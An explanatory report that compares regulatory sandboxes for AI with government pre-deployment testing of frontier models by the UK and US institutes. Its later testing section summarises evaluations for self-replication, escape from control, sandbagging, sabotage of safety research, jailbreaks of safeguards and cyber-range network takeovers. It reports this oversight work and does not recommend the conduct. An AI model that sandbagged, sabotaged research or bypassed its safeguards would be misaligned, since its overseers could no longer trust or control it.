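# Regulatory sandboxes and government pre-deployment testing of frontier AI models compared

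## What regulatory sandboxes and government model tests are

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial of a product under a regulator's supervision. The company gets guidance on how the law applies to its product, and often some relief from rules or penalties during the trial. Pre-deployment testing means examining an AI model's capabilities and safeguards before the developer releases it. Testing institutes, which are government technical bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, do this testing, mostly under voluntary access agreements with developers.

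Regulatory sandboxes and government model tests have separate origins, but both let public officials examine a technology while its makers can still change it. Financial regulators built the first sandboxes for firms whose products did not fit the existing rules. Governments set up testing institutes because a handful of companies were building AI models that officials had little means of assessing.

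### From clinical trials to AI sandboxes

The regulatory sandbox began in finance, with an idea borrowed from medicine. In 2014 George Osborne, then the UK's finance minister, commissioned a study of financial technology, or fintech. *FinTech Futures*, the resulting report by UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser Mark Walport, appeared in March 2015 and proposed "laboratories" where firms could try out new business models. Early experiments could use computer models instead of customers, and later ones would resemble clinical trials. Just as Britain's medicines regulator already supervised trials of new drugs and devices on patients, financial regulators could let a firm pilot a product on real customers, given ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close oversight.

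According to the UK government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), Osborne took up the idea in that month's Budget and gave the job to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how UK financial firms behave towards customers and markets. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) set out a design for a "safe space" where firms could test products "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences". An unlicensed firm could get a restricted licence that covered only the test. A licensed firm could ask for guidance on how a rule applied, a waiver, or a letter promising no enforcement action over the test. That promise bound only the FCA, so the firm stayed liable to its customers.

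The FCA's own example was automated investment advice. A firm could offer its algorithm's advice to a limited number of people, and a human adviser would review the advice before any transaction went through. The FCA also drew on clinical trials for its safeguards. Under one option, firms could test only on customers who had given informed consent and knew what compensation they could get.

The economic case for the sandbox was weaker than its legal design. The FCA suggested that regulatory uncertainty lengthens a product's time to market by about a third and lowers the valuation of young firms by about 15%, but both figures came from studies of medical technology and drug companies. The sandbox opened in June 2016 and received 146 applications in its first year, of which 41 went on to testing. The FCA tailored the safeguards to each test. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* mentions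 extra capital for some firms and penetration testing of others' computer systems. The report concluded that the sandbox had cut the time and cost of reaching the market, though the FCA was assessing its own programme.

Other financial regulators quickly copied the idea. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions, four years after the first one opened. Evidence on whether they work has emerged more slowly. The law professor Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, notes a positive correlation between the opening of a sandbox and venture investment in fintech. Policymakers have reported mixed results on competition, which the FCA had made its main aim.

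AI entered sandboxes gradually, often as one technology among several. The Datasphere Initiative's *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) lists 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries, up from 31 in the organisation's 2025 list. Much of the increase comes from wider counting. Only 21 of the 90 opened in 2025 or the first five months of 2026, and the 2025 list left out more than half of the 69 that had opened earlier. The earliest entry, from 2015, is a US Food and Drug Administration computing platform that the agency does not call a sandbox. The Datasphere Initiative classes 49 of the 90 as regulatory, 23 as "operational" (providing data, software or infrastructure for technical testing) and 18 as a mix of the two, so at most 67 resemble the sandbox the FCA built.

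The EU has gone furthest in writing sandboxes into law. Its AI Act of 2024 requires every member state to establish at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. Ahern points out that this is far from the original use of sandboxes in fintech, where regulators helped innovators through laws that weren't designed for their products. The EU instead wrote a new law for AI and attached sandboxes to it. EU sandboxes are therefore meant both to foster innovation and to teach companies to comply with the Act.

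### From Bletchley to the testing institutes

Government testing of advanced models has a shorter history. On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China agreed to have government agencies test next-generation models both before and after release. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists the parties as ten countries, the EU and nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

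The UK turned its four-month-old Frontier AI Taskforce into an AI Safety Institute, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. From the first day, the government said the institute would not declare any system safe or be responsible for release decisions. It also warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's capabilities. This arrangement differs greatly from Walport's clinical trial. A medicines regulator can keep a drug off the market and a financial regulator can refuse a licence, so companies have a reason to cooperate with them. The institute had no such power over AI developers and depended on their consent.

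In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation UK AISI. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute describes itself as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its researchers study misuse, whether AI behaves as its makers intend, and how people could keep control of it if it did not.

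The US counterpart, CAISI, has had three names. The US government announced it during the Bletchley summit as the US AI Safety Institute and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift of focus towards the potential of commercial AI, with work on safety and vulnerabilities continuing. In autumn 2026 the federal government began using "super intelligence" for artificial intelligence in general. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the new name did not change what counts as AI. Some experts find the term "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate,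 according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026).

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's current role, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also evaluates foreign models, and it needs no agreement to test those with published weights. For example, anyone could download and test GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai published the model's weights in June 2026.

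CAISI's place in government is less settled than UK AISI's. In June 2026, the month of a new executive order on advanced AI, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test findings. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A month later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader.

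### Models and systems

Sandboxes and testing institutes mostly examine different things. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, produced by training. It turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is what people use. It contains one or more models and the parts around them, such as a screen to type into, standing instructions, filters and connections to databases.

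The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes how France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked in a sandbox on a tool for jobseekers. France Travail, the French public employment service, built the tool on a large language model. The legal question was whether the tool could give useful results while handling no more personal data than it needed, as EU data protection law requires. After the trial, the CNIL recommended standardised prompts that direct users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block terms related to sensitive data. France Travail could adopt both measures without changing the underlying model, so they would not affect other organisations' products built on the same model.

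A testing institute with access to the underlying model would instead examine whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, whether it could help a novice make a pathogen, and how easily users can get round its safeguards. The results would apply, at least roughly, to every system built on that model, although a system's filters can remove a danger and its tools can add one. A clean result would not establish whether France Travail's product complied with data protection law, nor would a successful sandbox trial establish whether the model could help someone write malware.

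The line between a model and a system is not always sharp. A developer's own chatbot is a system, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards around a model as well as the model. Official bodies also use the terms loosely. AISI describes its work as testing "leading AI systems", and NIST writes of "commercial SI systems", with SI for super intelligence. EU law distinguishes the two more strictly. The AI Act places one set of duties on providers of general-purpose models and another on providers of systems. It defines a sandbox as a framework for developing and testing an innovative AI *system*, so a company that has trained a model but has no product yet has no obvious place in one.

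### Frontier models and general-purpose models

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. The governments at the Bletchley summit applied "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and to narrow systems that could do comparable harm. The term has no fixed technical boundary, so a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 is no longer near it three years later.

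The AI Act uses a much wider term, "general-purpose AI model", for a model that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different systems. As a rough guide, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations to train. A floating-point operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers.

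Within this class, the Act singles out models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at a million billion operations a second, would take about twelve days to reach that threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

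Developers can work out in advance whether a model will cross a compute threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable guide to capability over time. As computing power gets cheaper, more models pass $10^{25}$ without being anywhere near the most capable, and a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a very capable model below it. The Commission can adjust the figure. The US government's 2026 executive order instead uses a classified threshold of cyber capability, which outsiders cannot calculate.

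### The two mechanisms side by side

Sandboxes and testing institutes also differ in who takes part. The Future of Privacy Forum found that sandboxes usually admit groups of four to twenty organisations for between three months and two years. Some give priority to start-ups and other small firms. At the end, the sandbox authority (the regulator or government office in charge) often writes an exit report on what it did and learned. Testing institutes work with a far smaller pool of participants, the companies able to train a frontier model.

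| | Regulatory sandbox | Pre-deployment testing |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | To help new products reach the market lawfully and to teach regulators how their rules work in practice | To find dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before release |
| **Who enters** | Organisations that apply with a new product, often start-ups | A few developers of frontier models, mostly under voluntary access agreements |
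| **What officials examine** | An AI system in its intended use, with its data, users and legal duties | A model, usually together with its safeguards |
| **What the company gains** | Legal guidance, often some relief from rules or penalties, and possibly a faster route to market | Expert findings on security and misuse, in time to fix problems |
| **What the state gains** | Evidence on how existing or planned law fits the technology | Early warning of capabilities that bear on public safety and national security |

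## How a sandbox trial runs and which rules it relaxes

The AI Act sets out a procedure for sandbox trials and originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have a sandbox running. A year before that date, only Spain had one. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had communicated no plans, according to parliamentary research cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in uses such as hiring or university admissions, where errors can damage people's safety or fundamental rights.

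The EU then moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. The amendment to the Act, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the sandboxes were due. Countries can meet the obligation by joining another country's sandbox if it gives them equivalent coverage.

The amendment also postponed the rules that most participants would join a sandbox to learn about. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI used as a safety component in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company with a stand-alone system will have four months before the duties apply, and the authority may take three of those months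 to decide on the company's application.

The Act leaves much of the detail to an implementing regulation written by the European Commission. The Commission published a draft on 2 December 2025 and adopted the final version, Regulation (EU) 2026/2487, on 10 November 2026. National authorities therefore had to design their sandboxes for most of 2026 without knowing the final common rules. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the regulation's preamble.

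### One trial from application to exit

Suppose a start-up has built a tool that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it in the EU. It applies to its own country's sandbox authority with a form describing itself and its project. The European Commission's draft rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), required the applicant to be the system's provider or prospective provider, or a representative of one based abroad. The system had to be new to the market or about to undergo substantial modification. The start-up could apply together with an employer that planned to use the tool.

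Meeting those conditions would not guarantee a place. Under the draft, the authority also had to weigh:

- whether the project faced a regulatory or practical difficulty that called for a sandbox;
- how much the authority and others in the sector could learn from it;
- its contribution to the public interest and EU policy;
- its maturity and economic viability;
- how innovative the system was.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, objected to part of this list. In its March 2026 *Formal comments on the draft Commission Implementing Regulation*, it warned that authorities might find it "complex or even impossible" to assess economic viability, a criterion that does not appear in the Act. The final preamble allows authorities to consider a proposal's maturity in light of their own capacity. It also favours projects that raise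 unclear legal questions, since the answers may help other companies.

Article 58 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to decide on an application within three months. Rejected applicants can appeal, and under the final preamble, appeal procedures should include a hearing, access to the file and reasons for the decision. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing, while authorities may charge larger companies the cost of the service.

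Once the authority admits the start-up, the two agree on a sandbox plan. The draft required the plan to describe the system, set an end date, state the aims of the trial and list the legal requirements it would cover. For the hiring tool, the list might include the Act's rules on training data and human oversight. The plan also had to say whether the system would process personal data and, where the risks warranted it, set out safeguards and a way to report serious incidents. The EDPS also wanted the plan to specify which categories of personal data the participant could use.

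Testing can take place on the start-up's own computers, in a facility that the authority suggests, or with real users. A sandbox may be physical, digital or a hybrid of the two, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a guide from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. If the start-up wants an employer to try the tool on real applicants, the sandbox plan must include a real-world testing plan covering the people, places and period involved and how the parties will monitor the test. The authority and the start-up must also agree on specific safeguards for the people affected.

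During the trial, the authority gives guidance on what the law requires and helps identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights. It does not have to run the technical tests itself, but the final preamble encourages authorities to offer testing infrastructure or refer participants to it, for example at the EU's existing AI testing facilities. Under the draft, the authority had to keep secure records of the trial and could ask for more information when needed. If a system processes personal data, the data protection authority must take part in supervising that part of the work.

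The Act sets no maximum length for a trial but requires the length to suit the project's complexity and scale. The draft let the two sides agree to an extension no later than 30 days before the planned end. The authority can suspend a trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce.

At the end of the trial, the start-up can ask for written proof of the activities it completed, and the authority must produce an exit report. Neither document counts as approval to sell the tool. The draft gave the authority two months to deliver the report, which had to cover the legal questions examined in the trial, how the parties resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases.

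### Which penalties the EU waives

Article 57 of the EU AI Act relaxes penalties by barring authorities from fining a sandbox participant for infringing the Act, provided the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. Outside a sandbox, the provider of a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

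The rules still apply during a trial, and the Act gives authorities no power to suspend any of them. The authority keeps its powers to supervise and correct, so it could order the start-up to change its hiring tool even though it could not fine the company. The Act does, however, direct authorities to use their legal discretion to support innovation, which leaves some room for leniency.

The waiver extends to fines under another law, such as the EU's data protection regulation, only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. If the data protection authority never joined the trial, the start-up could still face a data protection fine. The EDPS also asked the Commission to state in the preamble that participants still need a valid legal basis for processing personal data. The final preamble omits this statement, but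 the requirement applies anyway under data protection law.

Participants also remain liable for damage to third parties. An applicant whom the tool wrongly screened out could seek compensation under the ordinary liability rules, as customers could in the FCA's original sandbox.

The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. It may therefore be unclear whether the waiver protects a company that enters with a substantially modified version of a product already on sale. A company that finishes its trial before December 2027 could not be fined for breaching the high-risk duties even without the waiver, because they will not yet apply to it. Until then, the waiver is mainly useful for the parts of the Act already in force, such as its list of prohibited practices.

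### Why companies may stay away

Participation is voluntary, and Ahern doubts that many companies will find it worthwhile. Her argument starts from the fact that the Act doesn't require a public authority to approve high-risk systems before sale. The provider goes through a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark found on many European products. If the provider follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write for this purpose, the system is legally presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover.

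A sandbox offers no such presumption. The start-up could spend months working with the authority and still have to complete the conformity assessment, although the people who check it must view the exit report favourably. Ahern names two other deterrents: authorities cannot relax the rules during a trial, and companies may worry about confidentiality.

The draft regulation gave some grounds for the worry about confidentiality. An exit report becomes public only if both sides agree, but the draft also let authorities publish key findings that contained no confidential information. It treated information as open to disclosure unless the sandbox plan marked it as confidential, so a company would have to identify its secrets before the tests had produced any results. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify whether an authority could publish key findings when the participant had refused to publish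 the report. The final preamble restates authorities' duty of confidentiality but does not resolve that question.

Ahern's comparison depends on companies having a workable alternative to the sandbox, but the standards that would provide one are also late. The July 2026 amendment cites delays in preparing them as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Without standards, a small firm has to interpret broad requirements itself or pay a lawyer, which makes free guidance from the authority that will enforce those requirements more attractive. That advantage should shrink as the standards appear. I expect the sandbox to stay attractive longest for products that no standard fits well.

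Ahern also warns of "sandbox arbitrage". If national authorities interpret the Act differently, companies could look for the most accommodating one. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) raises the same concern and notes that some authorities may have more resources than others. The final regulation is meant to limit such differences through common selection criteria and templates, which authorities may adjust only where strictly necessary. Templates can make application forms uniform, but they will do less to help regulators agree on questions such as whether a hiring tool has enough human oversight.

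### Schemes that change the rules

European sandboxes for other products can go further in relaxing rules than those under the AI Act. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 EU member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in general, under which companies can receive temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Several AI schemes outside the EU rely on exemptions of this kind.

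The UK government wants to use sandboxes across the economy. Its planned AI Growth Lab would let companies deploy AI products in live markets under close supervision, according to a minister's answer of 5 June 2026 in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, had announced a Regulating for Growth Bill. *UK businesses to get sandboxes, growth duty expands under regulatory reform bill* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the bill would let regulators temporarily relax rules for testing AI. Some requirements could be removed permanently if trials succeeded, according to Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech*. A British trial could therefore test whether a rule is needed, whereas an EU trial helps a company comply with a rule that stays in place.

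Those powers depend on the bill, which the government had announced but not introduced when the minister gave his answer. Later in June the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, launched an advisory version of the lab and promised legislation for the autumn, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *UK Launches Advisory AI Growth Lab With Legal Services Pilot*. The advisory lab brings regulators together to explain how existing rules apply, beginning with legal services, but it cannot change those rules.

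How far the powers should reach is contested. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked whether safety obligations would be among the "red lines" that nobody could modify in the sandbox. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the lab would have built-in safeguards.

In the United States, Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 lets a state office sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual companies. These agreements can reduce fines, give a company time to correct a violation before it faces a penalty, or set other terms to suit the product. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system would renew certain prescriptions without a doctor deciding on each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before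 the system could work alone. This resembles the FCA's early example, in which human advisers checked an algorithm's financial advice, but in Utah the human check would end after a set number of cases.

Texas uses broader waivers. Under its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, a company in the sandbox can test an AI system without a licence or other authorisation that state law would normally require. The attorney general cannot take action against a participant for breaking a waived rule. The Act's own prohibitions, such as the ban on AI designed to encourage self-harm, still apply. Participants must report every quarter on their system's performance and risks. Neither Texas nor Utah can waive federal law.

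Senator Ted Cruz's proposed SANDBOX Act would fill that gap. A company could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify federal rules that hinder its AI product. The company would have to describe the possible harms and how it would reduce them. The agencies responsible for the rules would review the request, but the bill would treat an agency that missed its deadline as having no objection. The White House office could also overturn a refusal. Under the FCA's model, by contrast, the regulator that knew a rule best decided whether to relax it.

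| Scheme | Relief during the trial | Length of trial | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No AI Act fines if the participant follows the plan and guidance in good faith | No fixed limit | Sandboxes due by August 2027 |
| UK AI Growth Lab | None in the advisory version; temporary changes to rules under the planned bill | Not yet set | Bill announced in May 2026 |
| Utah | Lower fines, time to correct violations, other negotiated terms | 12 months, with one possible extension of 12 months | Law since 2024 |
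| Texas | Waiver of certain state laws and licences | 36 months, with possible extensions | Law in force since January 2026 |
| SANDBOX Act | Waiver or modification of federal rules | Two years, renewable up to ten in total | Bill introduced in September 2025 |

These forms of relief most help a company whose product conflicts with a specific rule. Doctronic needed Utah's permission because states regulate who may prescribe medicine. A developer that wants to release a frontier model often faces no comparable barrier, because few laws anywhere require permission to do so.

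### Whether a frontier model can enter

A developer of frontier models can apply to an EU sandbox, but it needs to bring a product. The EU AI Act counts companies that develop general-purpose models as "providers", but Article 58 opens sandboxes to providers "of an AI system".

The implementing regulation does little to change this. Its preamble describes sandboxes as a way to test AI systems, and the draft's eligibility rules required an application to relate to a system. The preamble also states that any provider within the scope of the Act should be able to apply, which on its own would include a company offering only a model. Read together, these provisions would let OpenAI enter with a new tutoring product, and the authority would supervise the trial of that product rather than the underlying model.

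A provider would also gain little from putting a model through the procedure. The written proof and exit report are meant to help a provider through a conformity assessment, which applies to high-risk systems. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's duties on general-purpose models, so a national sandbox authority would be giving guidance on rules it does not enforce. The July 2026 amendment lets the AI Office open its own sandbox, but that too is for AI systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model.

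An authority can take three months to answer an application, and the parties must then negotiate a plan before testing starts. Leading developers sometimes release a new model within that time.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox also tests applications, not the full capabilities of the models beneath them. The government's media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation launched it in July 2025. It pairs companies that use generative AI with specialist testing firms, and grew out of a pilot with 17 such companies and 16 testers. The testers examine whether a finished application works reliably and safely in its setting, for example whether a summary leaves out something important from the original document. The scheme relaxes no rules, so it is closer to a supported testing programme than to the FCA's sandbox.

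Testing only applications can miss the structural causes of a risk, as the EDPS warned in its comments on the EU draft. Large language models can invent facts or reproduce biases in any sector, and the EDPS said purely sectoral trials might "observe only the surface manifestation of a risk". It suggested sandboxes dedicated to particular technologies, ideally combined with sectoral ones. The final preamble provides for sector-specific sandboxes but does not mention technology-specific ones. Even the EDPS's proposal would have concerned how language models behave in lawful products, not whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

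### What a supervisor examines

Ahern expects EU sandboxes to be used mainly to prepare for the conformity assessment. For a high-risk system, the provider must set up a process for managing risks, check its data for biases and write technical documentation. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure, and that people can oversee it. Much of the supervisor's work will be checking whether the provider's evidence meets these requirements.

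In 2021, before the AI Act, Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, for example, admitted a project by NAV, the national labour and welfare administration, to its sandbox. When someone has been on sick leave for months, NAV decides whether to call a meeting with the person and their employer. It believed it was calling many unnecessary meetings and wanted to use machine learning to predict how long people would stay on leave. A counsellor would see the prediction and decide whether to call a meeting.

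In its exit report of January 2022, Datatilsynet first considered whether NAV was allowed to do this. It concluded that NAV had a legal basis for using such predictions to support its counsellors, but it was much less sure that the law allowed NAV to train the model on the personal data of people who had been on sick leave. Even a technically excellent model could have failed on this legal question, and no accuracy test would have revealed the problem.

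The trial also examined fairness. If the model systematically overestimated one group's absences, people in that group might have to attend meetings that others did not. To detect such errors, a developer may need sensitive information, such as people's health or ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The EU's July 2026 amendment widens the circle of companies that may process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards.

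Finally, Datatilsynet and NAV considered how to explain the predictions. A counsellor who sees only "likely to be absent for eight more weeks" has little reason to disagree and may approve whatever the model produces. The counsellor needs to know which factors mattered in that case, and the person on sick leave needs an explanation they can understand and challenge.

All of this work concerned one use of one model, by staff trying to do their jobs properly. A test for dangerous capabilities has to consider a user who is trying to do harm. Such a user will rephrase refused requests, give the model extra tools and try many times, so the tester must do the same to learn how far the model can go. NAV could judge its model by how often it was wrong across thousands of ordinary cases and which groups the errors affected, but for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, a single success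 in a thousand attempts could matter more than the average.

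## How a government tests a frontier model before release

To find a success that rare, a testing institute needs access to the model, enough time to try many approaches and, ideally, a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Only the developer can supply these, so a test begins with an access agreement.

### Agreement and delivery

The US institute made its first access agreements in 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. They gave NIST access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests, and other developers of frontier models had no such agreements.

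UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. In April it agreed with its US counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. By the end of that year, the two institutes had together tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* that OpenAI and Anthropic were still taking part under updated memoranda. This brought the number of participating companies to five. Meta, which had joined the Bletchley arrangement, was not among those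 announced.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total may also include tests of models already on the market, since the agreements cover both. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes on AI and national security. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, where testers can use material that they could not put on an ordinary server, such as what an intelligence agency knows about weaknesses in a particular kind of network.

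An agreement does not guarantee access to every model. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

Developers that take part often give testers a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public version will have, or none. If a tester asks an ordinary chatbot for malware and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the malware. With the safeguards removed, testers can measure what the model can do. They can then restore the safeguards and measure how hard it is to bypass them.

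### What the testers look for

UK AISI tests for the cyber, biological and chemical risks that CAISI concentrates on. It also tests how well models work without supervision, whether they have the skills to escape human control, how well their safeguards hold and how they affect the people who use them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems.

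After choosing a risk area, testers need a threat model to decide what to measure. A threat model describes who might do harm, with what resources and by what route. The same AI model could add a great deal to a chemistry student's skills but nothing to those of a state weapons laboratory. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, told Cybersecurity Dive that "capability assessments are only as good as the threat models behind them". After the May agreements, the outlet reported that it was unclear what testing standards CAISI would use.

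UK AISI's biology and chemistry tests start with question sets. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique, and gave them to people with PhDs or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first outscored the biology experts in early 2024.

UK AISI also asks models to write complete laboratory protocols, because guiding someone through a procedure is harder than answering questions. Grader models score each protocol out of ten, and a score below five means at least one essential component is missing. The institute tested some protocols in a laboratory to check whether the scores were reliable. Models began producing feasible protocols in late 2024.

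The most direct evidence on misuse comes from human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people compared with the tools they already have. In one study, people without expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with frontier models and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with models (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Because this ratio compares odds rather than probabilities, a success rate of one in five in the internet group, for example, would correspond to a little over half in the model group.

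Laboratory work also goes wrong in ways that written protocols don't cover, so UK AISI tests troubleshooting advice separately. On those tests, the best models did up to 90% better than human experts. Models were worse at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right DNA sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

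In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test tasks for judging the risks AI models pose in chemistry. Scale developed it in partnership with the US government's CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem as a tool for government agencies.

Autonomy tests measure what a model can do without human direction. UK AISI gives models simplified versions of the steps needed to copy themselves to other computers, and of the research needed to build better AI. It also looks for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly in a test. Models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but as of December 2025 the institute had seen no evidence of a model trying it unprompted.

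Related tests check whether a model would sabotage safety research. Developers increasingly use their own models for this research, and a model that quietly did it badly could make its successors less safe. UK AISI simulated safety research inside an AI company and used the simulation to test pre-release snapshots (copies saved at one point in development) of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

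To test a model's safeguards, specialists try to write jailbreaks, which are inputs that get the model to answer requests it should refuse. UK AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. For some kinds of malicious request, jailbreaking one model took experts 40 times as much effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. That gain may not last, because in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and software can keep trying after a human attacker would give up.

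The Trends Report gives these changes in scores:

| Task | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level | Just over 10% completed (early 2024) | 50% completed (2025) |
| Software tasks that take a human expert an hour | Under 5% completed (late 2023) | Over 40% completed (mid-2025) |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | 5% completed (2023) | 60% completed (2025) |
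| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the expert baseline (2022) | 60% above it (2025) |

UK AISI acknowledges that its tests may generally underestimate models' full capabilities. The figures also stop at October 2025, and 2026 models have well exceeded them on cyber tasks.

### One cyber test in detail

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from public release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. UK AISI tested it before deployment and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

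The first part used capture-the-flag challenges. Each one hides a piece of text, the flag, inside a vulnerable computer system, and the model has to break in to retrieve it. Software can check the answer. The model had five tries at each of the harder challenges, with up to 50 million tokens per try. A token is a word or part of a word, so this limited how much the model could read and write. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

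UK AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising whole attacks, because real attacks combine many skills and a capture-the-flag challenge tests only one at a time. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of its ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

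Ten attempts is a small sample, so a model with a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly have succeeded three times. But even a 7% rate would be useful to an attacker who can try again, since ten attempts would give about an even chance of at least one complete takeover.

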